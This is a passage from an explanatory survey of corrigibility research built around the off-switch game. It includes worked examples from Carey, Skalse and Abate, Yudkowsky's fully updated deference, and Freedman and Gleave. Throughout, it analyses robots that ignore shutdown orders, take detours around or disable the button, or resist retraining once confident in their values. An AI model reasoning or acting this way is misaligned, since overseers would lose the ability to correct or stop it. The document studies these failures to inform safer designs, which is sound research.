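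Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. A robot that defers must still decide what to propose, and it can't do that well if it has discarded what it knew. Suppose there are ten possible actions, whose values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the human is rational. If the robot knows the values, it proposes the best action, which is worth 1.54 on average. If it knows nothing, it proposes one at random. The human approves half of these proposals, and the average value is 0.40, counting rejected proposals as zero. With only one possible action, both robots would produce 0.40, because the human can reject the ignorant robot's bad proposals without losing any value.

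Surplus features look like a better precaution than exaggerated noise, because in the simulations they made the robot more obedient early on without reducing the performance it could eventually reach.

### The Oversight Game

An obedient robot also takes up the time of the person giving it orders. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI agent and a human in a setting where supervision burdens both, and both have to learn when it is worthwhile. The agent doesn't need to be uncertain about what the human wants, and it never tries to infer her reward function.

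The agent has already been trained, and its designers don't change its behaviour. At each step it proposes an action. A control layer then chooses between "play", which means acting without asking, and "ask". At the same time, the human chooses between "trust" and "oversee". The proposed action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the human oversees, in which case she can replace the action or shut the agent down. Overman and Bayati deliberately gave her no way to stop an agent that plays, so that they could isolate what would make an agent ask of its own accord.

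Their main guarantee is that if the agent gains by switching from "ask" to "play" in some situation, the human doesn't lose by it. It requires two conditions. One is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which a single quantity $W$, the potential, tracks both players' incentives. Each player's expected total reward then splits into the potential and a remainder:

$$V_{AI} = W + D_{AI}, \qquad V_{H} = W + D_{H}.$$

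The agent's choices can't affect $D_{AI}$, and the human's can't affect $D_H$. The other condition, called the ask-burden assumption in the paper, is that $D_H$ doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

If the agent gains by playing, $W$ must have risen or stayed the same, because the agent's choice can't change $D_{AI}$. The change in the human's total is the sum of the changes in $W$ and $D_H$. Neither is negative, so the human's total can't fall.

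Giving the two players the same reward, as in the main experiments, is the simplest way to meet both conditions. The guarantee is then trivial, since whatever helps one player helps the other equally. Overman and Bayati also prove a version for rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward at every step is within $\kappa$ of a common one, the human can lose at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ when the agent gains by playing. This bound can be very loose. In one experiment, with $\kappa$ at 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 200, four times the penalty for a safety violation.

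The shared reward consists of a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If a safe pair of policies exists, the safe pair with the lowest total penalty is stable, meaning neither player can lower the penalty by changing its own policy without making the outcome unsafe. But the designers must be able to specify which actions are unsafe, and the off-switch game was meant for cases where they can't write down what they want.

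In one experiment, an agent learned an efficient route to a goal on a 10-by-12 grid, and the researchers then put lava across the route in three places. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so when she oversaw, she picked a random safe move. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Over training, the rate of violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps on which the players asked or oversaw fell from about 50% to 28%. The agent still reached the goal. When the researchers made the penalty for overseeing ten times that for asking and penalised each player only for its own choice, the agent asked on about 40% of steps and the human oversaw about 32%, again with no violations.

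The other experiment uses 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions. In one, a user asks an assistant to let everyone she invited to tonight's party through her smart lock. The assistant could misread the guest list or give the guests access that never expires. Asking and overseeing each reduce the reward by 3. The researchers estimate that the assistant's expected reward in this task is −32 if it always acts alone, about −18 if it is constantly supervised, and about +21 if it is supervised only at the two risky steps.

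Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one as the agent and one as the human overseer, on 114 of the tasks and tested them on the other 30. Over ten runs, the trained agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, while the overseer stepped in at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. Before training, both rates were already about 85% at risky steps and between 40% and 50% at safe ones, so training mostly reduced needless supervision. The models were also helped by instructions to ask or oversee when a task was ambiguous or risky. The experiment shows that two language models can learn to coordinate supervision when the reward depends on which steps are dangerous, but it has not been tried with a human overseer, who might get tired of being asked or miss a risk.

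## What if the robot's model of human values is wrong?

In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked some of the features its user cared about could serve her worse than a robot that just followed orders. The model was misspecified, meaning that its assumptions about human values or behaviour excluded the truth. A robot with a correct model can also stop deferring once it has little left to learn, but one with a misspecified model can stop while it is still very uncertain, and more evidence may not help.

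### A prior of zero

Conditionalization multiplies prior probabilities, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

Suppose the woman in the kitchen has given up coffee, so a pot is now worth −8 to her. The robot is sure she still drinks it, and is unsure only whether a pot is worth 4 or 10. It expects her to press the off switch by mistake 5% of the time when she wants coffee, and would expect her to press it 95% of the time if she didn't. When she presses it, the robot concludes that she made a mistake. Since a mistake is equally likely at 4 and at 10, even twenty presses wouldn't change the robot's beliefs about what a pot is worth to her.

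If the robot had given −8 a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, each press would have multiplied the odds of −8 by 95/5 = 19. The probability of −8 would have risen to about 2% after one press, 27% after two and 87% after three.

A robot that is also learning how reliable she is may take twenty apparent mistakes in a row as evidence that she is confused, rather than that its model of her values is wrong. Suppose the robot that is sure she likes coffee starts with a 1% probability that she is confused and gets the switch wrong 95% of the time. After two presses, that probability is about 78%, so the more she presses, the less the robot heeds her. Even the robot that allowed for −8 can fail to learn that she doesn't like coffee if it also allows for confusion. A confused woman who likes coffee and a reliable woman who doesn't would both press 95% of the time, so the robot can't use her presses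 to distinguish between them. It continues to treat the first explanation as about ten times as probable as the second, as it did at the start.

### Carey's sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a series of small games to show how such errors affect deference. At each step the human gives an order, and the robot hears it before acting. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth $2 - 52\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky path is worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows the value of $\theta$.

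The robot has the right formula with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, a programmer's sign error makes it believe that the risky path is worth $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. The robot has the correct prior over $\theta$ but doesn't know that its formula might be wrong. It assumes that the human orders the best action except less than 1% of the time, when she picks at random.

The faulty robot takes the risky path whatever she orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It treats an order to take the safe path as a slip, and since a slip is equally likely under either value of $\theta$, it learns nothing about $\theta$ from the order.

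The robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1 in 5% of games. Each of those games costs the human 50, which takes 2.5 off her average, and she can never gain more than 2 in any other game. Her average is therefore negative under every policy. If she gives the best possible orders, it is

$$0.5\times 2 + 0.45\times 1 - 0.05\times 50 = -1.05.$$

This result depends on the numbers Carey chose. If the chance of a sign error were below about 6%, the human could gain on average. A robot with the error would still ignore her, however rare the error was.

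Carey next adds an off switch to the risky path. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty robot expects carrying on to be worth 2 or 54, so it treats the order to shut down as another mistake. The best average payoff the human can get is still −1.05.

### Four repairs

Carey then changes the robot's code or its rewards. The last column of the table refers to the requirements Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent.

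| Design | Faulty robot when $\theta = 1$ | Human's average | Demand that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down | 0.9 | None in this game |
| The same, with a way around the button | Avoids the button | Negative | No gain from preventing a press |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down | 0 | No gain from pressing its own button |
| Indifference, avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | 0.9 | None in this game |
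| Indifference, avoiding the button pays a little | Avoids the button | Negative | No gain from preventing a press |

In the first repair, Carey hard-codes the robot to shut down on command and otherwise lets it choose as before. The human can now order the safe path and then order a shutdown if the robot reaches the button anyway. A correct robot earns her 1 and a faulty one earns her 0, for an average of 0.9. (She could raise this to 1.45 by letting the robot take the risky path whenever $\theta$ is 0.)

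This works only if the robot has to pass the button. In the next game, it can take a detour around the button. The faulty robot thinks the human is very unlikely to order a shutdown, since by its model that would be a mistake, but such an order would make it lose something it values at 28 on average. The detour removes that risk and has no penalty, so the robot takes it. The human again loses 50 in 5% of games.

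If a designer rewards the robot for accepting shutdown, a reward large enough to sway a robot with a wrong model of human values also sways one with a correct model. Both switch themselves off, and the human gets nothing from either.

The last repair is a simple version of utility indifference. If the robot shuts down at the button, it receives the utility it would have expected from carrying on from there. It then has no reason to mind being shut down, so if going around the button would lose it even a trivial amount of utility, it won't do so, and the human's average is 0.9 again. But if going around would gain it a trivial amount, it will. Carey thinks a gain is just as realistic as a loss, because a robot might find another use for the parts of its shutdown button.

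The designer could instead set the payment to match what the robot would earn by avoiding shutdown. The robot would then be indifferent, so its preferences would no longer determine what it does. If it followed a rule to obey the human in a tie, it would obey at every button, and Carey objects that this defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

### Which assumption fails

Carey traces the failure to the assumption that the robot's posterior over $\theta$ is correct. The theorem that an optimal robot never does worse on average than an obedient one depends on this assumption. The faulty robot interprets every order using the wrong formula, so its posterior is wrong and doesn't converge on the truth.

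The off-switch theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly assumes that the action's utility $U$ is drawn from the same distribution that the robot uses as its prior. Newer work often keeps this convention. For example, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that both players know the starting probabilities.

In Carey's button example, the faulty robot believes that $U$ is either 2 or 54. Like the robot whose range ran from 1 to 1,000, it sees no chance that the action is bad, so it gains nothing by deferring to a rational human. If she stops good actions by mistake with probability $e$, it expects to lose $28e$. The theorem still correctly predicts what this robot will calculate. But the robot calculates its incentive to defer from its own beliefs, which no longer have anything to do with what deferring is worth to the human.

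*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey for the claim that a wrong prior over the human's rationality or values can leave an agent incorrigible. Carey's games cover only the sign error, but Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problem if the games were changed trivially, and that a bad discount rate can cause related problems.

### Would a broader prior help?

An obvious reply is that the designers should have let the robot doubt its formula. In Carey's game, even a little doubt can make the robot obey. Suppose the robot gives the correct formula a probability of 1%, and the human picks at random 1% of the time. When $\theta$ is 1 and she orders the safe path, the robot's probability that the risky path is worth −50 rises from 0.5% to 50%. The risky path's expected value is then about −11, so the robot obeys.

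At a probability of 0.1%, the robot ignores that first order because it still expects the risky path to be worth about 21. If she has three possible orders at the button and tells the robot to shut down, the robot raises its probability of a disaster from 9% to about 97% and shuts down without any special code. The off switch works as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped, provided that the robot initially gives the truth some probability.

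The designer has to know which doubts to include, but if she had thought of this sign error, she could have corrected it. Carey argues that a robot protected in this way would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. Fifty yes-or-no questions about what a person values already give about $10^{15}$ combinations, and for each one the robot has to work out how the person would behave if those were her values. Real designers would use approximations. Carey writes that unless these are free of bugs and able to learn whatever matters in every future situation, the theorems "are no substitute for a working shutdown button".

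Computing with a large set of possible goals has become easier since 2017. Overman and Bayati describe AssistanceZero (2025) as the first scalable method for solving assistance games, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals in the video game Minecraft. That is strong evidence that size alone is not the obstacle. But even an enormous set can leave out the human's true goal, and a sign error in the code that scores the goals would affect every one of them.

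Breadth also doesn't solve the problem of the confused coffee drinker. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review proofs that a learner can't reliably work out both a person's rewards and her way of making mistakes from a single stream of behaviour. If the learner prefers whichever combination is simplest overall, there will always be degenerate solutions that fit the data. To get around this, Schwarzer and colleagues propose first collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known. The method assumes that people make similar mistakes on tasks where the rewards are unknown.

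### Which errors about behaviour are harmless?

The error Carey studied was in the formula for human values. A robot can also have the right set of possible values but the wrong model of how people act on them. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out which errors of this kind inverse reinforcement learning tolerates. They consider a robot that has observed a person enough to know her policy exactly, meaning how likely she is to take each action in each state. The robot then looks for a reward function that would produce this policy under its model of her.

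In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked when the inferred reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, and when it at least has the same best policies.

| Robot's model | How it is wrong | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | How error-prone she is | The ranking of all policies |
| Noisily rational | Her pattern of mistakes, though she may take any action and the best ones are always likeliest | The best policies |
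| Perfectly rational | Anything at all | No guarantee |
| Any standard model | How much she discounts the future | No guarantee |
| Any standard model | How her actions affect the world | No guarantee |

The error in the first row need not change the robot's decision in the off-switch game. It only rescales the inferred rewards, as it does for the maximum-likelihood robot of Milli and colleagues, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it in the same way. Suppose the robot assumes twice the true $\beta$ and learned everything it knows about $U$ from her choices. Its $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are then all doubled. Both sides of the condition for deferring, $|\mu| \le \sigma^2/2\beta$, also double, so the robot makes the same decision as before. A prior stated in fixed units would break this scaling, and the decision could then change.

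Modeling the human as perfectly rational works badly because the robot then learns little from the human's choices. A person who never makes a mistake reveals which action is best but not how much better it is than the others.

The 2023 paper used an all-or-nothing test and suggested that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct result. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this isn't guaranteed. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where two functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they are opposites. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, the robot can't rule out an error of 0.5. By their formula, that is an angle of 60 degrees between the two reward functions, which would be unrelated at 90 degrees.

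To see how a tiny error can do this, give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. For someone with discount factor $\gamma$, these additions cancel over time except for the first term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, which she can't influence. They therefore have no effect on her behaviour. At a different discount factor $\gamma'$, they add up to

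$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma - \gamma')\sum_{t\ge 0}(\gamma')^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.91, $\gamma'$ is 0.90 and $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, each visit to that state appears to be worth an extra 10, before discounting. $\Phi$ can be any size, so a small error in the discount factor can produce an error of any size in the reward.

Small errors in the observed policy can also lead the robot to infer the wrong preferences. A person who is almost indifferent between two drinks chooses almost at random, so a slight misreading of her behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate show that every behavioural model in which policies vary continuously with rewards has this weakness, including the noisily rational model.

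### Worst cases and ordinary cases

These are worst-case results over all reward functions, including strange ones in which huge terms almost cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a designer might avoid some of them by restricting the set of possible rewards. But the true reward would have to be in the restricted set, and that condition failed in Carey's game.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too prove that a tiny error in the model of the human can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, but their proof has to distort her behaviour at exactly the actions the robot happened to observe. They then prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

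$$\frac{2}{c}\times(\text{average error in the model of the human}).$$

The average is over the states she visits, and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive to her, raising it further can't make that action more attractive again. Even a simple navigation problem in the paper violates this assumption. In the paper's experiments with grid worlds, a lunar-landing game and demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

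Skalse and Abate object that this bound assumes a single best-fitting reward function, when there is rarely only one, and that it measures distance badly. If two sets of reward parameters are both close to zero, they can be very close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. This objection matters for an off switch because whether the robot should stop depends on the sign of $U$. The experiments are still the better guide to what usually happens, and they suggest that improving models of people is worth the effort.

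In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), a large error in the model, wrongly assuming that a person was noisily rational, did far more damage than the irrationality itself. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward because she couldn't see a distant one. A robot that assumed she could see both would conclude that the nearby reward was worth almost as much to her as the distant one, or more. Real people plausibly differ from the standard model in several such ways at once, and published estimates of how much they discount the future vary widely.

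The robot may get no warning that its model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong behavioural model still yields a well-defined reward function, though not necessarily the person's own. In an AI Alignment Forum post, Steinhardt and Evans warn that a model can predict behaviour accurately without having inferred the values behind it.

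### Designing for a model that is wrong

Some recent work makes weaker assumptions about people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, and infers the preferences of someone who is still learning what to do. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) asks whether behaviour can reveal a person's bias at all. Earlier work often assumed that it could, given enough data.

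Other researchers let the robot look for gaps in its model. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on methods in which a robot checks how well its set of possible rewards explains what a person has taught it, and flags anything the set can't explain. The robot then asks her to choose between examples that would resolve what it couldn't explain. This takes less computation than starting with every possible reward, and the robot no longer has to treat everything it can't explain as her mistake.

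Such checks depend on the rest of the robot working properly. Carey makes this objection to the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot obeys until it has tested its model against the human's orders. A robot might be unable to distinguish a good action from a bad one, record both as the same action, and always perform the bad one when it acts for itself. It would predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then do the wrong thing indefinitely, never shutting down if shutting down was the good action.

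Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override a value-learning robot. The robot should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the robot's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not design one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the robot a small set of separate utilities instead of relying on a learned reward alone. The paper counts the off switch as working in a given state if the robot would actually end up off after waiting and then being ordered to switch off. It proves that these utilities are enough to make the robot corrigible in a version of the off-switch game. A designer no longer needs a correct model of everything people value to keep the switch working, but the robot must still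 correctly predict what will happen when someone presses it.

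## Does deference last once the robot has learned what it can?

Even a robot with a correct model has less reason to defer as it learns, because the more it knows about what the human wants, the less it can learn from her decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility with Soares and others, thinks this defeats the plan of using uncertainty to make a machine accept shutdown. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A robot is "fully updated" once it has taken in all the evidence it expects to get.

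### How fast the incentive shrinks

Suppose the robot's belief about an action's value is a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 1$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 1$. If the human is rational, the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is 0.083. Now suppose that before deciding, the robot sees $n$ noisy signals of the action's value to the human, each with a normal error of standard deviation 1. Its $\sigma$ is then $1/\sqrt{1+n}$. The signals would usually change $\mu$ too, but suppose it stays at 1.

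| Signs seen | $\sigma$ | Chance that the action is bad | $\Delta$ with a rational human | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 0.42% |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

Asking a question that lowers the payoff by 0.01 is worthwhile at the start but not after three signs. It stops being worthwhile when $\sigma$ falls to about 0.58, which happens after only two signs, while the robot still gives the action a 4% chance of being bad.

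Δ is positive in every row, as it must be if asking carries no penalty and the human is perfectly rational. Under those conditions, even a robot with no uncertainty left is at worst indifferent between deferring to her and bypassing her. It has a reason to bypass her only if asking carries a penalty, she might make a mistake, or it has a wrong belief about what she wants. The last column gives the error rate below which the robot defers, $L/(G+L)$, for a human who errs equally often in both directions. After 15 signs, the robot defers only if she makes fewer than about one mistake in 560,000 decisions.

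As the robot learns, its incentive to defer, Δ, falls more slowly when the decision is close than when the robot has a clear view of its own. If $\mu$ is 0, Δ is about $0.4\sigma$, so it is still 0.1 when $\sigma$ is 0.25.

The off-switch game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same move, but a robot that has stopped asking might still leave the switch alone. It has a reason to disable the switch only if it expects the human's presses to do more harm than good. If she errs 1% of the time, a robot that has seen 15 signs expects to lose about 0.01 per action by leaving the decision to her. It would disable the switch if it expected to lose less than 0.01 by doing so.

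### The option of learning first

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* starts with the case for uncertainty. An AI gives each of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, a 1/3 probability of being the right one. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI believes that its programmers, left to themselves, would achieve something fairly good under whichever function is right. It begins to optimize $U_1$, then sees the programmers heading for the shutdown button. It infers that $U_1$ is wrong, which leaves $U_2$ and $U_3$ with a probability of 1/2 each.

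The AI can carry on with $U_1$, switch to $U_2$ or $U_3$, aim for the best compromise between those two, or shut down and leave things to the programmers. Let $u$ be the compromise outcome, and let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be what the programmers would achieve if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right. Shutting down beats the compromise when

$$\tfrac12 U_2(u) + \tfrac12 U_3(u) < \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3).$$

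Suppose the AI could score 100 by optimizing the right function and 0 by optimizing the wrong one. The compromise scores 50 either way, and the programmers would score 60. Shutting down is then the best of the five options, even though the programmers are much less capable than the AI. (In the off-switch game, shutdown counts as 0. Here it is worth 60 because people go on pursuing their goals afterwards.)

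This doesn't work for every pair of utility functions. If $U_2$ counts paperclips and $U_3$ counts staples, filling half the universe with each would probably score higher than anything people would do, so the AI would have no reason to hand control to people.

Yudkowsky adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids shutdown, studies people until it has nothing more to learn, and then optimizes whatever function it has inferred. If the AI identifies the right function and the delay lowers the score by 10, this option scores 90. The AI therefore resists shutdown while it still considers $U_2$ and $U_3$ equally likely. Shutting down would be better only if the programmers could score more than 90, so the argument is strongest for a machine that is far more capable than they are and loses little by taking time to learn.

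Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch and consult that source instead. This could happen with the kitchen robot. Suppose the woman makes the wrong decision about the coffee 10% of the time, so deferring to her is worth 5.08. A shopping list on the counter correctly indicates which drink she wants 95% of the time. A robot that disables the switch, reads the list and follows it can expect 5.54. Once it has read the list, it gains nothing by deferring as well, because her decision is less reliable than the list.

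### Acting now on what it will learn later

Arbital argues that a sufficiently capable AI would not allow a long safe period while it is still learning. If it can predict that it will eventually want to run things without human interference, it already has a reason to protect its ability to do so.

Let $T$ be the goal the AI would have after taking in all the evidence it could reasonably get. The AI would average over any uncertainty that evidence can't settle, so $T$ works like an ordinary utility function. The article concludes that the AI will be exactly as corrigible as one that had $T$ as a fixed goal from the start. According to the article, $T$ will probably be far from what people want for every method of learning values that anyone knows how to write down.

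The comparison with a fixed goal holds for shutdown but not for everything else the AI does. An AI that doesn't yet know what $T$ is can't pursue it, so it still has reasons to watch people, ask them questions and put off irreversible steps. But it can do all of this while keeping the button out of their reach.

The AI would also resist changes to its way of learning. If its programmers wanted to replace the rule that turns evidence into goals with one that would lead to something other than $T$, the AI would resist for the same reason that a paperclip maximizer would resist being changed to value staples.

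One possible fix is to make the AI believe that it can never find out which function is right. But it deferred to its programmers only because it expected their behaviour to depend on which function was right, so it can learn the answer by watching them. If they would behave the same way under both functions and still do well, the AI could probably find something that does even better under both. And if its doubt had nothing to do with people, it would have no reason to defer to them.

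The programmers believe that the AI will reach the wrong conclusion even after it has considered all the evidence, including their attempt to shut it down. Giving the AI the same belief about itself is hard, because an agent that accepts new evidence normally updates on it and then trusts the result. Yudkowsky compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told you that whichever you choose will be fatal. An AI in a similar position might conclude that every plan based on its own reasoning will fail, and that it should therefore shut down. The article suggests this as a direction for research but does not offer a design.

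### Many rounds and many questions

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes three assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that asking her carries no penalty. In this version, she can tell the robot to shut down but can't force it to, so the robot chooses whether to comply.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that this action is worse than being off. In a one-round game it would comply, but here 99 rounds remain, and she might like the second action. If that action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 a round, proposing it next has an expected value of 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, while shutting down is worth 0. So instead of shutting down, the robot does nothing for the rest of this round and proposes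 the second action in the next.

The human had only one way to say no, and she used it both to reject an action and to end the game. The robot hasn't doubted her judgement. Freedman and Gleave fix this ambiguity by letting her also say "wait". If she could say "wait" but tells the robot to shut down instead, the robot infers that none of its other actions is worth staying on for.

This repair requires much more of the human. To choose correctly between "wait" and "shut down", she has to judge everything else the robot might propose. If the robot has just frightened her and she orders it off before considering those other proposals, it has reason to treat her order as a mistake.

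Mistakes also lose more value when the game is repeated. Suppose every proposal is good, but she wrongly shuts the robot down 1% of the time. In a one-round game, this loses 1% of the value. If a shutdown is permanent and the game has 100 rounds, the robot has only a 37% chance of completing them all. On average it completes about 63 rounds, which loses 37% of the value.

Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes in long games, because they may have to evaluate whole plans that branch with each answer. A plan with ten yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 paths. One workaround is to approve only plans in which the robot asks about one small, simple action at a time. But a reader of the post pointed out that small actions aren't always easy to judge. For example, a person approving a machine's messages one bit at a time couldn't tell whether the messages were safe.

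Asking about every small action also takes a lot of her time, since the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the game. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion, which would make it safe but practically useless. Once questions carry a penalty, the optimal robot sometimes acts without asking, though it may still shut down when told to.

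They are reluctant to call such a robot simply incorrigible. In their examples, disobedient robots mostly wait, look for more information or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal the human has just rejected. They suggest that such "near-corrigible" behaviour could prevent the worst outcomes, and that researchers should try to define it.

This is a reasonable hope for a robot with a good model of the human, but the evidence is a few worked examples. In a comment under the post, Gleave acknowledges that a wrong model is still a problem, since a robot convinced that you love vanilla ice cream may not believe you when you ask for chocolate.

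### Does a robot with the right values need a switch?

A common reply to Yudkowsky is that a robot that has learned what people want can safely ignore the switch. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compares such a robot to parents who, because they care about their toddler, don't act on the child's angry wish that they were dead.

Shah also expects a robot with a long future to be very patient about learning. If it will be serving people for a billion years, spending a thousand years on one question takes only a millionth of that time. That is worthwhile if the answer has more than about a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the remaining time.

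The bell-curve formula supports his point about patience. Multiplying both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by a million also multiplies Δ by a million. After 15 signs, Δ is about 1.8 instead of 0.000002, so asking is well worth a penalty of 0.01. With the same penalty for asking, the robot therefore stops deferring on small matters long before it stops on large ones.

Raising the stakes doesn't relax the limit on human error, however, because $G$ and $L$ grow together. After 15 signs, the robot still ignores anyone who errs more than about once in 560,000 decisions. People may be more careful when more is at stake, but the biggest decisions can also be the hardest to judge.

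Within the model, a robot with the right values and the relevant facts needs no off switch, and the human is better off if it ignores her mistakes. But people want an off switch in case the robot's values are wrong, and a robot that is confident in its values will ignore the switch whether or not those values are right.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short debate between Russell and Yudkowsky about whether deference lasts. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect rule for learning human values would produce a machine that nobody needed to correct. But he argues that if the programmers left out one line of the rule, the machine would not let them put it back.

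Russell answers that the robot's goal needn't be perfect. If it is slightly wrong but people still get 99.9% of the best possible outcome, they are probably far better off than they would be on their own. That is hard to dispute, but his answer assumes that a small error in the goal leads to a small loss in the outcome. Suppose a person cares about ten things, and a robot divides 100 units of resources equally among nine of them because its goal leaves one out. If her utility is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, she gets about 5% less than the best possible. If it is the product of the amounts, because she can't do without any of the ten, her utility is zero.

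### Would a broad prior keep the robot asking?

Russell thinks Yudkowsky's argument describes a robot that is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. Russell's robot would start with a weak prior that rules out very little and converge gradually. Meanwhile, it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe.

Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops exploring when it doesn't expect further evidence to be worth getting, which can happen well before it is certain. The bell-curve robot does this when it stops asking with a 4% chance of being wrong. By its own calculation, the expected loss from not asking is less than 0.01. If its prior and its model of the human are sound, so is the calculation, and nobody should object to the robot no longer asking. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two disagree about whether the AI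 could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct.

Russell also applies the off-switch theorem to the sixth option, since "stay on and keep observing" is an action the robot can propose. If it is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem. If it might do harm, for example because the robot is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the robot does best to announce it and let the human decide.

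This is a good answer as long as the robot thinks she might have a sound reason to object. In Yudkowsky's scenario, she objects because of what the robot will do once it has finished observing. A robot that is certain its final goal isn't bad can't see this as a sound reason. If it also sees no harm in the observing itself, its $L$ is zero, and even a small chance that she will stop it by mistake makes deferring worse than carrying on.

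### Preferences that change

People change their minds, so a robot that knew exactly what someone wanted last year would still have something to learn. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lists mistakes and changes in human preferences among the reasons to want a machine that accepts updates to its goals. Could changing preferences also keep an uncertain robot deferring?

Suppose the value of an action to the human drifts every day by a random amount with variance $q$, and every day the robot sees one noisy sign of it with variance 1. The robot's own variance $P$ settles where each day's sign removes as much doubt as the day's drift adds:

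$$P = \frac{P+q}{P+q+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{-q+\sqrt{q^2+4q}}{2}.$$

If $q$ is 0.1, the robot's standard deviation settles at about 0.52. With $\mu$ at 1 and a rational human, Δ is then about 0.005. If $q$ is 0.01, the standard deviation settles at about 0.31 and Δ at about 0.00005. The robot remains uncertain in both cases, but its incentive to defer settles below the 0.01 penalty for asking a question. If the robot stopped seeing signs, its uncertainty would grow again, and with $q$ at 0.01, a question would be worth asking after about 24 days.

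So changing preferences can make a robot return to the human from time to time, provided its designers built in the possibility of change. But the robot still won't be open to every kind of correction. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post observes that an assistance game lets people correct the robot's beliefs about its objective, but not the assumptions it uses to form those beliefs. The robot will keep interpreting evidence by the same rule, however often people's preferences change.

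*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives deference its own utility, ranked above the reward for the robot's task. Deference therefore doesn't depend on the robot being unsure, and nothing the robot learns about the task can outweigh it. The paper's guarantees also cover games with many steps. The drawback is that the robot will obey an order to shut down even when it correctly believes the order is a mistake.

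## Could the robot influence the human's decision to switch it off?

A robot that puts obedience above its task can still gain by influencing which orders it receives. Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which the robot can block its own shutdown or cause it. They show that when the value of the task and the value of being on or off add together, the robot will always respect the human's command only if its utility depends on that command. One utility function that works gives the robot a bonus for being on or off as the human wishes, with the bonus larger than any difference in the value of the task.

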